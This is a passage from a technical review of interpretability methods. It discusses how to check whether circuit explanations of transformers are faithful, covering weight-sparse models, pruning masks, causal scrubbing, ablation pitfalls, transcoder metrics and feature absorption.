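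That conclusion depends on the tests being able to detect a real difference, so Makou and colleagues checked them on small transformers they had trained to follow two rules. One rule was to copy a token from earlier in the prompt, and the other was to ignore the prompt and give a memorised answer. A different cue indicated each rule. Ablations confirmed that six of the trained models used different components for the two rules. In all six, the circuits differed both in their edges and in how they worked.

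## Models trained to have readable circuits

Gupta and colleagues decided in advance which parts of their small transformers would do what. A less artificial approach is to let a language model learn its own circuits while constraining its training so that they stay simple enough to read. If this works, researchers can trace circuits through the model's own parts without a surrogate. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) tried this at OpenAI in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* by forcing most of a transformer's weights to be zero.

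### Forcing most weights to zero

The models resemble GPT-2 and learn to predict Python code. Most have eight layers and a residual stream 2,048 numbers wide. After every training step, Gao and colleagues keep only the entries with the largest absolute values in each weight matrix and set the rest to zero. They start with all the weights and gradually keep fewer over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand is nonzero. They also keep only the largest quarter of activations at each point in the network.

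A neuron with so few connections can't easily spread a concept over many residual channels (single coordinates of the residual stream), because each channel it writes to uses up one of its few nonzero weights. A short note from the project, *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, adds that sparse weights rule out interference, the accidental connections that made it hard to read the weights between transcoder features.

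Each node in these circuits is a single neuron, a single channel of an attention head, or a single residual channel at the point where a layer reads it or writes to it. Each edge is a single nonzero weight. A neuron that reads one channel and writes to one channel therefore counts as three nodes and two edges.

### Pruning with a learned mask

Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model chooses between two completions, such as a single or a double quotation mark at the end of a string. For each task they look for the smallest set of nodes that can still do it. Every node $i$ gets a switch $m_i$, which is 1 if the node stays and 0 if it goes:

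$$x_i \;\rightarrow\; m_i x_i + (1 - m_i)\,\bar{x}_i$$

Here $\bar{x}_i$ is the node's average over the training text, so this is mean ablation. The same switches apply to every prompt and every token position. The search then minimises

$$L_{\text{task}} + \lambda \sum_i m_i$$

Gao and colleagues begin their search for good settings at $\lambda = 0.0001$, where removing a node is worthwhile if it raises the task loss by less than 0.0001. A switch jumps from 0 to 1, so its true gradient is zero almost everywhere. The researchers use the slope of a smooth curve instead, which lets them train all the switches together by gradient descent. They then adjust the number of nodes until the task loss is 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86 per cent for the right token. They also rescale the circuit's output logits, and say it is unclear whether this is justified in principle.

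Training a mask directly optimises the circuit's performance, which the attribution methods don't do. It finds much smaller circuits than a gradient ranking does, but it can also more easily select a combination of nodes that does the task in a way the full model doesn't.

Gao and colleagues compared a sparse model with a dense one that predicts code equally well. At any given task loss, the sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller on average. Removing only the circuit from the sparse model severely damaged its performance on the task, so the rest of the model can't do the task well without it.

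### The circuit that closes a string

The circuit for choosing the closing quotation mark has 12 nodes and 9 edges, few enough to describe in full:

1. The embedding of the opening token writes to the residual stream. Single and double quotes use different channels.
2. Two neurons in the first MLP layer read these channels. Neuron 985 is positive for either kind of quote, so it detects that a string has opened. Neuron 460 is positive for a double quote and negative for a single one.
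3. A head in layer 10 uses the first neuron's signal as its key and the second's as its value. Its query at the last token is roughly constant, so the keys alone determine where it attends. It finds the opening quote and copies its type.
4. The copied value raises the logit of the matching closing quote.

OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) calls these connections both sufficient and necessary for the task. These components also do other things. The circuit uses only 9 of the 41 edges between the rest of the network and the two neurons and the head's key and value channels. Only some of the circuit's nodes keep the same meaning across all the training text.

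A second circuit allowed a more demanding test. The model chooses whether to close a list with one bracket or two by detecting opening brackets and averaging that signal over the preceding tokens. This average falls as the list gets longer. If each opening bracket contributes 1, two of them give 0.2 over ten tokens but only 0.05 over forty. Gao and colleagues therefore predicted that the model would mistake a long nested list for a flat one, and it did. They also made it close a flat list with two brackets by putting unmatched brackets in a comment beforehand. The long-list failure occurred in the full, unpruned model, and the attack also worked on dense models of similar ability. These results are better evidence than the circuit's score because the inputs were not used in the pruning.

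The bracket circuit was harder to isolate. Its six main channels have 283 edges to the rest of the network, and Gao and colleagues had to remove some redundant parts by hand and rescale others to compensate. They doubt that anyone could have traced it without a specific task in mind. They only partly explain the circuit for a third task, tracking whether a variable holds a set or a string. They chose all three tasks because the circuits looked simple, and each took a researcher about a day.

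### What the authors concede

Gao and colleagues say that their circuits do not fully pass causal scrubbing, a stricter test that swaps in activations from other inputs wherever the explanation implies that the swap should make no difference. One requirement is that values with the same claimed meaning be interchangeable. If a neuron is supposed to mean only "this variable holds a string", any value it has when the variable holds a string should work equally well. The circuits met this requirement on some tasks but not others, partly because some nodes carry information in how strongly they activate. The bracket circuit, for example, uses different activation strengths for different nesting depths.

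Causal scrubbing also requires that a supposedly irrelevant node can take any value it has on ordinary text. Mean ablation tests only the average value, and in early experiments the researchers found the full requirement much harder to satisfy. They argue that mean ablation is still informative because, although it may give the circuit unnatural inputs, they expect those inputs to hurt performance much more often than help. The reported circuits should therefore be too large, if anything.

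The researchers avoided activation patching between paired prompts, although it gave better scores, because it misses any part of the circuit that does the same thing on both prompts. In the set-or-string task, that includes the part that copies the variable's name.

### The cost, and bridges to ordinary models

A weight-sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as a dense model of the same ability. Graphics processors multiply solid blocks of numbers quickly, but they lose this speed when zeros are scattered among the weights. Better software could narrow the gap, but Gao and colleagues think sparse models can never be as efficient as dense ones. Making a model of a fixed size sparser simplifies its circuits but worsens its predictions. Enlarging the model while keeping the same number of nonzero weights improves both, but the researchers struggled to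 keep circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They do not expect to ever train a frontier model this way.

They therefore tried to use sparse models to explain ordinary ones. They trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense model, with a "bridge" before every attention and MLP layer. Each bridge has an encoder that converts the dense model's residual stream into the sparse model's, and a decoder that converts it back. Training rewards accurate conversion in both directions. It also includes mixed runs, in which one model computes the early layers and the other computes the rest, and rewards outputs that match the dense model's.

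To test a bridge, the researchers pick a channel in the sparse model, change its value from $a$ to the value $a'$ that it has on a contrasting prompt, and add the corresponding change to the dense model:

$$\Delta h_{\text{dense}} = s\,(a' - a)\,w$$

The vector $w$ is the bridge's translation of that channel, after a correction for scale, and $s$ is a strength between 0 and 1. Changing the channel for quote type from double to single made the dense model much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quote. Changing a channel that helps predict a colon after "while True" had a similar but weaker effect when the prompt ended in "return True".

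With a bridge, the sparse model becomes a surrogate for the dense one. Gao and colleagues compare each bridge to an SAE whose features are the sparse model's residual channels. The two experiments suggest that the dense model has a direction for quote type and uses it, but not that it computes or reads that direction the way the sparse model does. As with Olah's single-layer transcoders, having to match the dense model before every layer limits how far the sparse model can diverge, but it could still compute differently within a layer. Each mixed run also switches between the models only once. A model with four transformer blocks has eight attention and MLP layers, which gives $2^8 = 256$ possible mixtures, and training omits most of them.

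### Do pruned circuits describe the model?

A pruned circuit can misrepresent the sparse model it came from, even without a bridge. *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (Drori, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a replication on two-layer models trained on simple stories. On two tasks, sparse models again had smaller circuits than a dense one. On a third, predicting question marks, only two of the three sparse models had smaller circuits, and the difference was smaller.

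Drori's concern came from earlier vision research, in which similar masks could extract good performance from networks with random weights. These networks had learned nothing, so the solution must have come from which parts the mask kept. One commenter compared this to the lottery ticket hypothesis, the idea that large untrained networks contain small subnetworks that can learn well. But those subnetworks are trained after selection, unlike the random networks in the vision research.

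Drori used a nonsense task to test whether masks could also find a circuit in a language model for something the model does not do. The real task was to continue "when leo ran to the beach," with "he" and the equivalent sentence about Mia with "she". The nonsense task required "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. Pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right on the nonsense task more than 95 per cent of the time, compared with about 10 nodes for a similar loss on the real task. Circuit size therefore helps somewhat to distinguish the two tasks, but 30 nodes is still a small circuit for behaviour the model does not have. The result is less extreme than the one with random weights, because a trained model already distinguishes male from female names and the mask only has to connect that signal to the wrong words.

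Drori then compared circuits for real tasks with the models they came from. In the original model, one important attention head attends strongly from the last token to the name. The pruned circuit has no query or key nodes for that head, so the head attends equally to every token. The circuit still works because its remaining value nodes are strongly active only on names. It therefore omits a step that the model performs, and the omission can't be detected from the circuit alone.

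Some nodes also played different roles in the pruned and original models. In one circuit, a node was active on questions and lowered the logit of the question mark. In the original model, the same node's activation at the end of a sentence did not predict whether the sentence was a question. Another node responded to the gender of the first name in the pruned model but not in the original. Labels based on these nodes' activations in the pruned model would therefore have been wrong for the original.

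The most direct evidence comes from a simplified indirect-object task, with prompts such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him". The correct pronoun matches the gender of the first name. The prompts used for pruning always paired a male name with a female one, so a circuit could also succeed by choosing the pronoun of the opposite gender to the second name. The original model does not rely on that shortcut, because it was right 81 per cent of the time when both names had the same gender, compared with 89 per cent on mixed pairs. Drori ran the pruning 100 times with different random starting points, and 77 of the circuits reached the target loss. Many of those 77 had learned the shortcut and gave the right pronoun almost no probability on same-gender prompts.

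Normalisation may let a pruned circuit perform well even when it has lost much of the useful signal. Suppose the final vector has size 10 and a component of 2 towards the right answer. Normalising divides by the vector's size, which gives 0.2. If pruning reduces the component to 0.5 and the vector's size to 1, normalising gives 0.5, so the circuit becomes more confident despite losing three quarters of the useful signal. When Drori fixed the divisors at their original values, the circuits became much larger. They generalised better in one model but worse in another, so this doesn't fully solve the problem.

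Drori used zero ablation because it usually gave smaller circuits, but admits that mean ablation might have given more faithful ones. A commenter who seems to have worked on the original experiments was surprised that zero ablation gave smaller circuits, because mean ablation had generally done so in "our experiments". The commenter did not dispute the examples of changed nodes and attention patterns, and called them "very crisp".

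The difference in ablation limits how far the criticism applies to Gao and colleagues' circuits, but the criticism still weakens their defence of mean ablation. Unnatural inputs might usually hurt performance if someone chose the ablated nodes blindly, but optimising the mask favours choices that help. Another commenter, who had seen similar problems in related work, explained that ablating many nodes can produce almost any result if their effects cancel in the right way. The commenter suggested letting an adversary choose which discarded nodes to ablate to maximise the loss, so that a circuit that depended on a lucky cancellation would fail.

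Drori blames the pruning algorithm and draws no conclusion about weight-sparse training itself. This criticism casts less doubt on the bracket circuit than on most others, because the bracket circuit predicted new failures in the unpruned model. It casts more doubt on the 16-fold difference in size, which Drori proposes measuring again with a pruning method that passes a test of faithfulness. *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable* instead avoids task-specific pruning altogether, using an automated pipeline to test whether single weights make sense across the whole training distribution.

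### Sparse activations in a story-writing model

Researchers can also leave the weights dense and limit how many neurons are active. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a five-layer model on TinyStories, a collection of short children's stories written by GPT-4. Each MLP layer has 8,192 neurons, but only the eight with the largest activations on each token contribute to the layer's output. A dense model with an eighth as many neurons predicts the stories about equally well.

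The researchers measured readability by having GPT-4o mini describe a neuron from the texts that activate it most, then use the description to predict whether the neuron was active on new examples. Its predictions were right 87 per cent of the time for the sparse model and 61 per cent for the dense one, compared with 50 per cent for random guessing.

For circuits, they rank MLP neurons by their effect on the predicted word and add them by a search until the circuit alone almost reproduces the model's probability $P$ for that word:

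$$F = \frac{P_{\text{circuit}}}{P_{\text{full}}} \qquad C = \frac{P_{\text{ablated}}}{P_{\text{full}}}$$

These are the earlier faithfulness score and circuit completeness without the baseline subtracted. $P_{\text{circuit}}$ is measured with the MLP neurons outside the circuit set to zero, and $P_{\text{ablated}}$ with those inside it set to zero. Zero is a more natural replacement here than in most models because nearly every neuron is already zero on any given token.

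For "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", 11 neurons gave $F = 0.96$ and $C = 0.20$ for the word "eat". Of 15 further prompts, 14 reached an $F$ of at least 0.95 within 50 neurons, with a median of 12. These circuits are small, but comparing them with all 40,960 neurons somewhat overstates how small, because a ten-token prompt can activate at most 400 neurons when eight are active per layer at each token.

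Circuits with high faithfulness scores were not always complete. For "She brushed her hair and looked in the", three neurons were enough for $F = 0.96$, but removing them left "mirror" with 90 per cent of its original probability. The model evidently had other ways to reach the word. The attention heads stayed intact throughout, so the circuits don't explain what the heads contribute. The model was at least 80 per cent confident on all 16 prompts.

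Korznikov and colleagues also used the model to test surrogates. They trained a transcoder and an SAE on one MLP layer. Each had as many features as the layer has neurons, and as many active at once. The vectors that the neurons write to the residual stream are known, so the researchers could find the closest learned feature to each one. The average cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions, was 0.71 for the transcoder and 0.47 for the SAE. The transcoder did better in every variation they tried. But 0.71 corresponds to an angle of about 45 degrees, which is a large error given that the transcoder has the same form as the layer it approximates.

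The model gives researchers a known set of neurons to compare features with, but not a known circuit. Nobody designed the route from "hungry" to "eat", and the evidence for it still depends on ablation. Most of the neurons respond to simple things such as loud noises, the word "who" or the moral at the end of a story. Korznikov and colleagues say that a model this small can't represent abstract reasoning or broad knowledge of the world, so it is unclear whether neurons would be as readable in a model that could.

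## Intervention tests on language models

An ordinary language model has no planted circuit to check an explanation against, but researchers can change part of the model and see whether the explanation correctly predicts the effect. For an in-model circuit, this test mainly shows whether the circuit is complete and correctly labeled. For a surrogate, it also has to show that the surrogate responds to changes the same way the model does.

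### Causal scrubbing

A faithfulness score tests a list of nodes and would be the same even if every label researchers gave those nodes were wrong. Causal scrubbing, which Gao and colleagues' circuits did not fully pass, also tests the labels. Researchers at Redwood Research proposed it in 2022, and *Circuit Tracing* describes it as an early principled approach to evaluating explanations.

Suppose an explanation claims that one attention head tells the later layers whether the subject is singular or plural, and that nothing else affects the verb. The test then works as follows:

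1. Take a prompt, such as "The teachers near the school".
2. Find another prompt on which the head should carry the same information, such as "The cats behind the fence", and give the head its activation from that prompt. If the explanation also covers how the head gets its information, make the swaps among the head's inputs instead, and so on back to the tokens.
3. Give every component that the explanation leaves out its activation from a random prompt.
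4. Run the rest of the model and repeat over many prompts.

If the explanation is right, the model should do about as well after scrubbing as before. Suppose its loss is 1.0 when intact, 3.0 when all activations come from random prompts, and 1.4 after scrubbing. The explanation accounts for $(3.0 - 1.4)/(3.0 - 1.0) = 80$ per cent of the performance. If the head also indicates that the subject is a person, and later layers use this, the swap from teachers to cats will do damage that a faithfulness score could not detect.

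The random values in step 3 can also reveal problems that mean ablation misses. Suppose the logit difference is $3 + v$, where $v$ comes from a discarded node. On the task's prompts $v$ is 0, but on other text it is 4 or −4 equally often. Mean ablation sets $v$ to 0, so the logit difference stays at 3. Random values make it 7 or −1, so the model is wrong half the time. The task evidently depends on something that keeps $v$ at 0, which the explanation omits.

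Passing the test is weaker evidence for an explanation than failing is against it, because a more specific explanation allows fewer swaps. If someone claimed that a node's value depends on every word of the prompt, no other prompt would match, so the test would change nothing and the explanation would pass.

### Statistical tests of a circuit

In 2024, Claudia Shi and colleagues designed statistical tests for three properties expected of circuits. According to *Circuit Tracing*, the tests check whether the circuit preserves the behaviour, whether the behaviour is localised in it, and whether the circuit is minimal.

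One way to test preservation is to count how often the circuit does better than the full model on a prompt. If the two are equally good, each should win about half the time. With 200 prompts, the circuit would win 100 on average, with a standard deviation of about 7. If it won 118, that would be evidence that it differs from the model, because chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven only about 1 per cent of the time. Counting wins ignores their size, so a circuit that was always worse by 0.01 would fail, while one that was far too high on half the prompts and far too low on the rest would pass.

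To test localisation, researchers remove the circuit and check whether the remaining model's scores are statistically independent of the full model's. If the prompts that were easy for the full model are still easier than the others for the remaining model, some of the relevant computation lies outside the circuit. This test can reveal more than the circuit completeness score, which could be close to 0 on average even if the remaining model still did better on easy prompts than on hard ones.

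To test minimality, the researchers remove one edge at a time from the circuit and measure the damage. To estimate how much damage removing an irrelevant edge would do, they add a random path to the circuit and remove an edge from that path. Removing one of the circuit's own edges should do more damage. Testing many edges also requires a stricter threshold, because at the usual 5 per cent level about five out of 100 irrelevant edges would seem to matter by chance.

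Shi and colleagues applied the tests to circuits built into a model and to circuits found in trained models. The built-in circuits largely met the three expectations, and the others met them to varying degrees. A failed test shows which claim about a circuit is too strong. The circuit can still be useful, since a strict test with enough prompts will reject almost any approximation.

### Backup components

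All these tests rely on the assumption that removing a part shows what it was doing, but the backup heads in the indirect-object circuit are a counterexample.

The following figures illustrate the problem. Component A adds 3.0 to the logit difference, B adds 0.2, and the rest of the model adds 0.5, for a total of 3.7. When A is missing, B adds 2.8 instead of 0.2.

| Removed | Logit difference | Fall |
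|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.7 | – |
| A | 3.3 | 0.4 |
| B | 3.5 | 0.2 |
| A and B | 0.5 | 3.2 |

Ablating a component can make it look minor even if it supplies most of the answer in the intact model, because a backup component may take over. A sign of this is that removing both components hurts performance far more than the sum of the drops from removing each alone. The number of combinations to test grows quickly, since the 144 heads of GPT-2 small form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 groups of three.

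Researchers can avoid this underestimate by measuring what A writes directly to the output, which here would give 3.0. This direct contribution shows what A does in the normal run, whereas ablation shows how necessary A is. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen and colleagues consider necessity too narrow a standard for a similar reason. They often find several mechanisms contributing to an answer in parallel, and a mechanism can be worth identifying even if the model could produce the answer without it.

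Attribution graphs show only the features that are active on the prompt, so they miss backup features that activate only after an ablation. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that such components could dampen the effect of a perturbation. They also hold attention patterns fixed when they intervene, so a head can't compensate by attending elsewhere. This may make a feature seem more necessary than it is when attention can change freely.

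### States the model never meets

Ablation can also exaggerate a component's importance. Suppose two neurons, $a$ and $b$, are always both 0 or both 1, and a later neuron computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(a - b)$. In normal use the later neuron is always 0. If a researcher sets only $b$ to 0 on a prompt where both are 1, the later neuron rises to 1 and may disrupt the output. Each value is normal for its neuron, but the combination never occurs in the intact model, so the disruption is not evidence of what $b$ does there.

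Swapping in activations from other prompts can put the model in a state that it wouldn't reach on any natural prompt, especially when an experiment replaces many components at once. In 2024, Miller and colleagues found that seemingly insignificant details of the ablation strongly affected faithfulness scores.

Experiments on transcoder features can push a model even further from normal. Setting a feature's activation to zero removes the feature, and activations are never negative in normal operation, but Ameisen and colleagues often had to set features to negative multiples of their original values to change the output meaningfully. In the acronym example, where the model completes a made-up name with "DAG", their standard intervention reversed the sign of every feature in a group. For the group that promotes an "A" in the second position, this had little effect on the answer, and they had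 to multiply the activations by −5 to change it.

When the researchers activated a feature that had been inactive, they often set it well above its normal range. They suspect that the features capture only part of each mechanism, so a normal-sized change leaves the rest in place. This explanation is plausible, but some of the successful experiments still used activations that the features never have in practice.

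### What a successful intervention shows

To change a feature in the original model, Ameisen and colleagues first calculate how the change would alter the MLP outputs over a chosen range of layers. They hold those outputs at the new values, then let everything except the attention patterns run normally from the end of the range. This avoids counting an effect twice. If a CLT feature writes to layers 2 and 3, the model's own layer 3 might also react to the change in layer 2, and adding the feature's vector at both layers would then overstate its effect.

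Part of every prediction is therefore almost certain to come true. Suppose a graph shows feature A activating B, which activates C, which promotes a word. The link from A to B is computed from fixed vectors and fixed attention weights, and the experiment uses the same ones, so suppressing A is almost certain to reduce B. The experiment tests the graph mainly by showing whether C and the word then change as predicted.

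Many of the reported experiments pass that test, at least in the direction of the effect. For "36+59=", Haiku's graph has separate paths for the last digit and the approximate size of the sum. When the researchers suppressed the features for the final 6 in 36, the features for sums ending in 5 weakened, but those for sums near 92 barely changed. The model answered 98, with the right tens digit and the last digit of 9 + 9. By the same reasoning, suppressing the features for the final 9 in 59 should have given 92, from 6 + 6, but the model answered 91. Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading too much into the exact numbers.

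The experiments are better evidence for the two paths than for the details. The researchers usually changed whole groups of features, checked whether other groups went up or down, and used the range of layers with the largest effect. An attribution graph predicts much more than this, since it gives every edge a size.

### Scoring an attribution graph

Ameisen and colleagues also report several overall scores, which differ widely because they test different things:

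| Measure | Result | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction error | 11.5% (18-layer model), 21.7% (Haiku) | MLP outputs, given the original model's activations |
| Top-token agreement | 50% (18-layer model) | The answer when the CLT replaces every MLP layer |
| Graph completeness score | 0.80 (cross-layer), 0.78 (per-layer) | How much input to the important nodes comes from something other than errors, on one prompt |
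| Replacement score | 0.61 (cross-layer), 0.37 (per-layer) | How much influence runs from the prompt's tokens to the output without starting at an error, on the same prompt |
| Rank correlation | 0.72 | Whether features with more predicted influence have larger effects |
| Cosine similarity | About 0.8 | Whether both models change in the same direction, one layer after a perturbation |

If the reconstruction error is a squared error, like the one in the training loss, the missing part of the vector is longer than the percentage suggests. It would be about a third as long as the true output in the 18-layer model ($\sqrt{0.115} = 0.34$) and nearly half as long in Haiku ($\sqrt{0.217} = 0.47$).

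Top-token agreement is a harder test because errors accumulate across layers, and one bad mistake anywhere can change the answer.

The two graph scores measure how much the local replacement model's output depends on the errors that researchers add back. Let $I_t$ be the influence of node $t$ on the output, and $e_t$ the share of its input that comes directly from error nodes. The graph completeness score is a weighted average:

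$$\frac{\sum_t I_t\,(1 - e_t)}{\sum_t I_t}$$

The replacement score counts only influence that runs all the way from the tokens to the output. Suppose a token activates one feature, which activates a second, then a third, then the output, and each of the four steps takes 20 per cent of its input from an error. The completeness score is 0.80. The replacement score is $0.8^4 = 0.41$, because each step loses 20 per cent of the influence that remains.

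This helps to explain why cross-layer transcoders have a much higher replacement score than per-layer ones but almost the same completeness score. The scores in the table come from the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via". If its graphs had the same average path lengths as those for the Copenhagen analogy (2.3 steps for cross-layer transcoders and 3.7 for per-layer ones), equal losses at each step would give replacement scores of about $0.80^{2.3} = 0.60$ and $0.78^{3.7} = 0.40$, close to the reported 0.61 and 0.37. This rough calculation combines two prompts, but it suggests that most of the cross-layer transcoder's advantage here comes from shorter paths. The replacement score would be higher for shorter paths even if they came from skipping real steps, as in the two-layer toy model.

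Pruning lowers the scores further because the removed nodes count as errors. On another acronym prompt, a graph with 236 nodes had a completeness score of 0.87. Pruning it at the default setting left 55 nodes and lowered the score to 0.70, and a stricter setting left 27 nodes and lowered it to 0.58.

Neither score measures whether the transcoder uses the same mechanism as the original model. A transcoder that reconstructed every MLP output perfectly through a different mechanism would have no errors, so both scores would be 1.

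### Comparing how the two models respond

The remaining two measures do compare the graph with the original model. On 20 prompts, Ameisen and colleagues ablated every feature in the graph, recorded how much each later feature changed, and compared these changes with the influence the graph assigned to each pair of features. The rank correlation was 0.72, where 1 means the two orderings are identical and 0 means they are unrelated. The graph is therefore a useful guide to which features affect which others.

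The figure is weaker evidence of a shared mechanism, because it reflects only the ranking of the effects and ignores whether one feature strengthens or weakens another. It may also include some of the direct links that the experiment is almost certain to confirm.

In a broader test, the researchers made the same change in the local replacement model and in the original, then compared how activations changed in later layers. They altered upstream features, added features' encoder vectors to the residual stream, or added random directions. One layer later, the changes in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. The two figures are consistent, since vectors of equal length with a cosine similarity of 0.8 have a normalised squared error of $2 - 2 \times 0.8 = 0.4$. Taking the square root, the discrepancy is already more than 60 per cent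 as long as the change itself.

The discrepancies then compound from layer to layer. The predicted direction of the change gradually becomes less accurate, and the predicted size can be far off. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the frozen normalisation causes the errors in size. The original model divides by the current size of its residual vector, which limits how far a disturbance can grow, while the local model keeps dividing by the size from before the disturbance.

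Larger dictionaries reconstruct the MLP outputs better, but their predictions in these tests were slightly less accurate in direction and worse in magnitude. This is direct evidence from a language model that lower reconstruction error doesn't imply a more faithful mechanism. Per-layer transcoders predicted directions about as well as the CLT did. They had a lower squared error after one layer, but in the largest dictionaries their errors accumulated slightly faster.

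Ameisen and colleagues note that these results seem at odds with the success of their individual experiments. Those experiments were coarse, which helps explain the difference. A graph can correctly show whether one group of features strengthens another and still poorly predict the size of the effect ten layers later.

### Errors that are not random

Studies of SAEs suggest that their errors are more systematic than random noise. In 2024, Gurnee replaced activations in a language model with their SAE reconstructions and found that this changed the predictions more than moving the same activations an equal distance in a random direction. The part that the SAE misses therefore matters more than its size suggests. Random errors in a surrogate might be fairly harmless, because a small change in a random direction mostly misses the directions that later layers use.

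Engels and colleagues found, also in 2024, that a simple linear function of the original activation could predict much of the SAE's error, which would not be possible if the error were random noise. They also found that larger SAEs had high error on mostly the same passages as smaller ones, so adding features may not be enough to remove the error. These results concern SAEs, and transcoder errors could behave differently. But they are a reason not to treat an error node as a small amount of noise just because the reconstruction error is low.

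### Features that fail to fire

A surrogate can also omit something without leaving any error. In 2024, Chanin and colleagues called this problem feature absorption, in which a specific feature activates in place of a general one on some inputs. They studied features that seemed to detect a word's first letter but stayed inactive on some words that began with that letter. *Circuit Tracing* gives the example of a feature for American cities "except for New York and Los Angeles".

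The sparsity penalty encourages this. Suppose the model represents "American city" with a direction $g$ and adds another direction for each city, where all these directions are at right angles to each other and have length 1. New York is then $x = g + n$ and Chicago is $x = g + c$. Ideally, the dictionary has one feature for $g$ and one for each city. On New York, the features for $g$ and $n$ then each have an activation of 1, so the total activation is 2.

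Training can lower this total by giving the New York feature the decoder vector $(g + n)/\sqrt{2}$, which already includes the general direction. The two features then compute

$$f_{\text{city}} = \mathrm{ReLU}\left((g - n) \cdot x\right) \qquad f_{\text{NY}} = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(\sqrt{2}\,n \cdot x\right)$$

On Chicago, the city feature is $1 - 0 = 1$, as it should be. On New York, it is $1 - 1 = 0$, and the New York feature is $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$. Multiplying the New York feature by its decoder vector reconstructs $g + n$ exactly. The total activation falls from 2 to 1.41, so the loss is lower when the city feature does not activate on New York.

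In a circuit, this would make the model seem to treat the two cities differently. Ablating the city feature would change the model's outputs on prompts about Chicago but not on prompts about New York. A reader could conclude that the model doesn't use the general concept for New York, although $g$ is equally strong in both activations. No error node would show the gap, and the graph scores would not fall.

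Features can also split into narrower ones. For example, Ameisen and colleagues report that Haiku's features for predicting "during" became less general as the CLT grew. Smaller CLTs might avoid some of this splitting but would capture less of the model's computation. Other researchers have proposed "Matryoshka" SAEs, which are meant to let broad and narrow features coexist.

### Transcoders on an edited model

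Researchers usually train a surrogate once and reuse it, so it matters what happens when the model changes. Friedman and Song (2026) tested this in *Circuit-Diff* by changing one fact at a time in Gemma 2 2B. They used MEMIT, which alters a fact through small changes to the weights of several MLP layers, here layers 3 to 10. One edit moved the Eiffel Tower from Paris to Rome. They then made attribution graphs of the original and edited models with the same CLT, trained only on the original.

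Across 20 edits, the replacement score on prompts about the edited fact fell by a median of about 0.3, while the graph completeness score fell by only about 0.06. Neither score changed much on prompts about related, unedited facts. A surrogate can therefore remain accurate in general but fail on the edited fact.

The difference between the two falls probably depends on where the new errors occur. Suppose a path runs through ten nodes that initially receive no error input, and then 40 per cent of the first node's input comes from an error. The other nine still have no error input, so the completeness score drops only to 0.96. But everything from the prompt has to pass through the first node, so the replacement score drops to 0.6. An edit that alters how the model processes "Eiffel Tower" could create such a bottleneck. Friedman and Song similarly suggest that error nodes take over what the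 CLT can no longer represent, but they note that they infer this from two aggregate scores.

Training the CLT further on the edited model did not restore the replacement score. This is weak evidence that retraining can't work, because the training used general text and stopped after only 100 steps. The stopping rule depended on performance on ordinary text, which one edit had hardly affected. When the researchers put ten facts into the same model, the replacement score on edited prompts fell from 0.47 to 0.36, and the completeness score fell from 0.85 to 0.82.

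The old CLT was still informative about the edit. Features that appeared after the Eiffel Tower edit included some for Italy, ancient Rome and the papacy. Friedman and Song then activated such features in the unedited model, across 24 edits. The top 5 per cent raised the new answer's logit by about 10, compared with about 6 for the same number of features ranked highest by influence alone. The features ranked by influence alone suppressed the old answer about as well or better. These figures are optimistic because the researchers used the most effective strength and layer for each set.

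### Near-perfect agreement on narrow prompts

Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?*, report much higher agreement between a replacement model and the original. They studied how Qwen 3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters handle an assistant's stored memories. The models extract facts from a conversation, decide whether to add, update or delete a memory or leave it unchanged, and answer questions from the stored memories. With per-layer transcoders, the replacement model's most likely token matched the original's on 97.3 to 98.7 per cent of prompts, which is all but two to four of the 150 prompts used for each model.

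The memory prompts all end with a fixed opening, such as the start of a field for the chosen action, after which only a few kinds of token make sense. *Circuit Tracing* used varied text and left out the prompts on which the original model was most confident. The contrast with its 50 per cent therefore doesn't show that these transcoders are better.

Mao and colleagues also don't specify whether their replacement model included the error terms. If it did, the agreement would be automatic, apart from rounding. The reported average KL divergence between the two models' output distributions is below 0.003 at every size, which is small enough to be consistent with the error terms being included.

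Whether the errors were included affects one of the paper's main claims. In the smallest model, ablating ten features from the circuit for managing memories clearly reduced the probability of the chosen action, but similar ablations had no detectable effect on extracting facts or answering questions. Mao and colleagues use the high agreement to rule out poor transcoders as the reason. If the errors were included, high agreement wouldn't rule out poor transcoders, because the missing computation might be in the error terms.

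### Edges that explain little

The connections between features may be hard to interpret even when the individual features are readable. In a LessWrong post, David describes trying to replicate Marks and colleagues' method for finding sparse feature circuits, using SAEs on GPT-2 small. The replication scored each feature by its activation times the gradient of the loss. It scored each connection by how much one feature contributed to the loss through another, after subtracting any effect that ran through features in between.

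David argued that if a circuit explains an answer, the last feature before the output should at least help explain that answer. The top feature matched the model's most likely next token on only two of five prompts. One feature promoted a closing bracket after "Copyright (C", and the other "question" after "To be or not to be, that is the". For "The biggest name in basketball is Michael", the top feature promoted surnames that go with Michael, but the model gave "Jordan" an 81 per cent probability.

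The edges were even less helpful. The strongest inputs to the bracket feature were two features with no clear meaning and one for casual exclamations. The exclamation feature and one of the unclear features were also among the inputs to the "question" feature. These connections don't explain why the model predicted a bracket in one case and "question" in the other.

This test is small and uses an old model, and considering only one feature may be too narrow, since several often promote a word together. The test also doesn't contradict the finding that ablating features can be effective. David reports that ablating a series of features with a clear shared meaning had sensible effects on the output. The complaint is that the graph did not show why those features were active.

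David concludes that circuits need features that span several layers, and cites Anthropic's CLT account of addition as a success. The edges in that account are more informative, but CLTs can merge separate steps, so clearer edges alone would not show that the new circuit is closer to the model's own.

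## Repeat runs and random controls

Researchers often report one circuit from one run of a search algorithm, or one set of features from one trained surrogate. If a second run gives a very different result, it is unclear which result to believe, or whether the difference matters. A method may also find convincing structure where there is none, as pruning masks did in vision networks with random weights.

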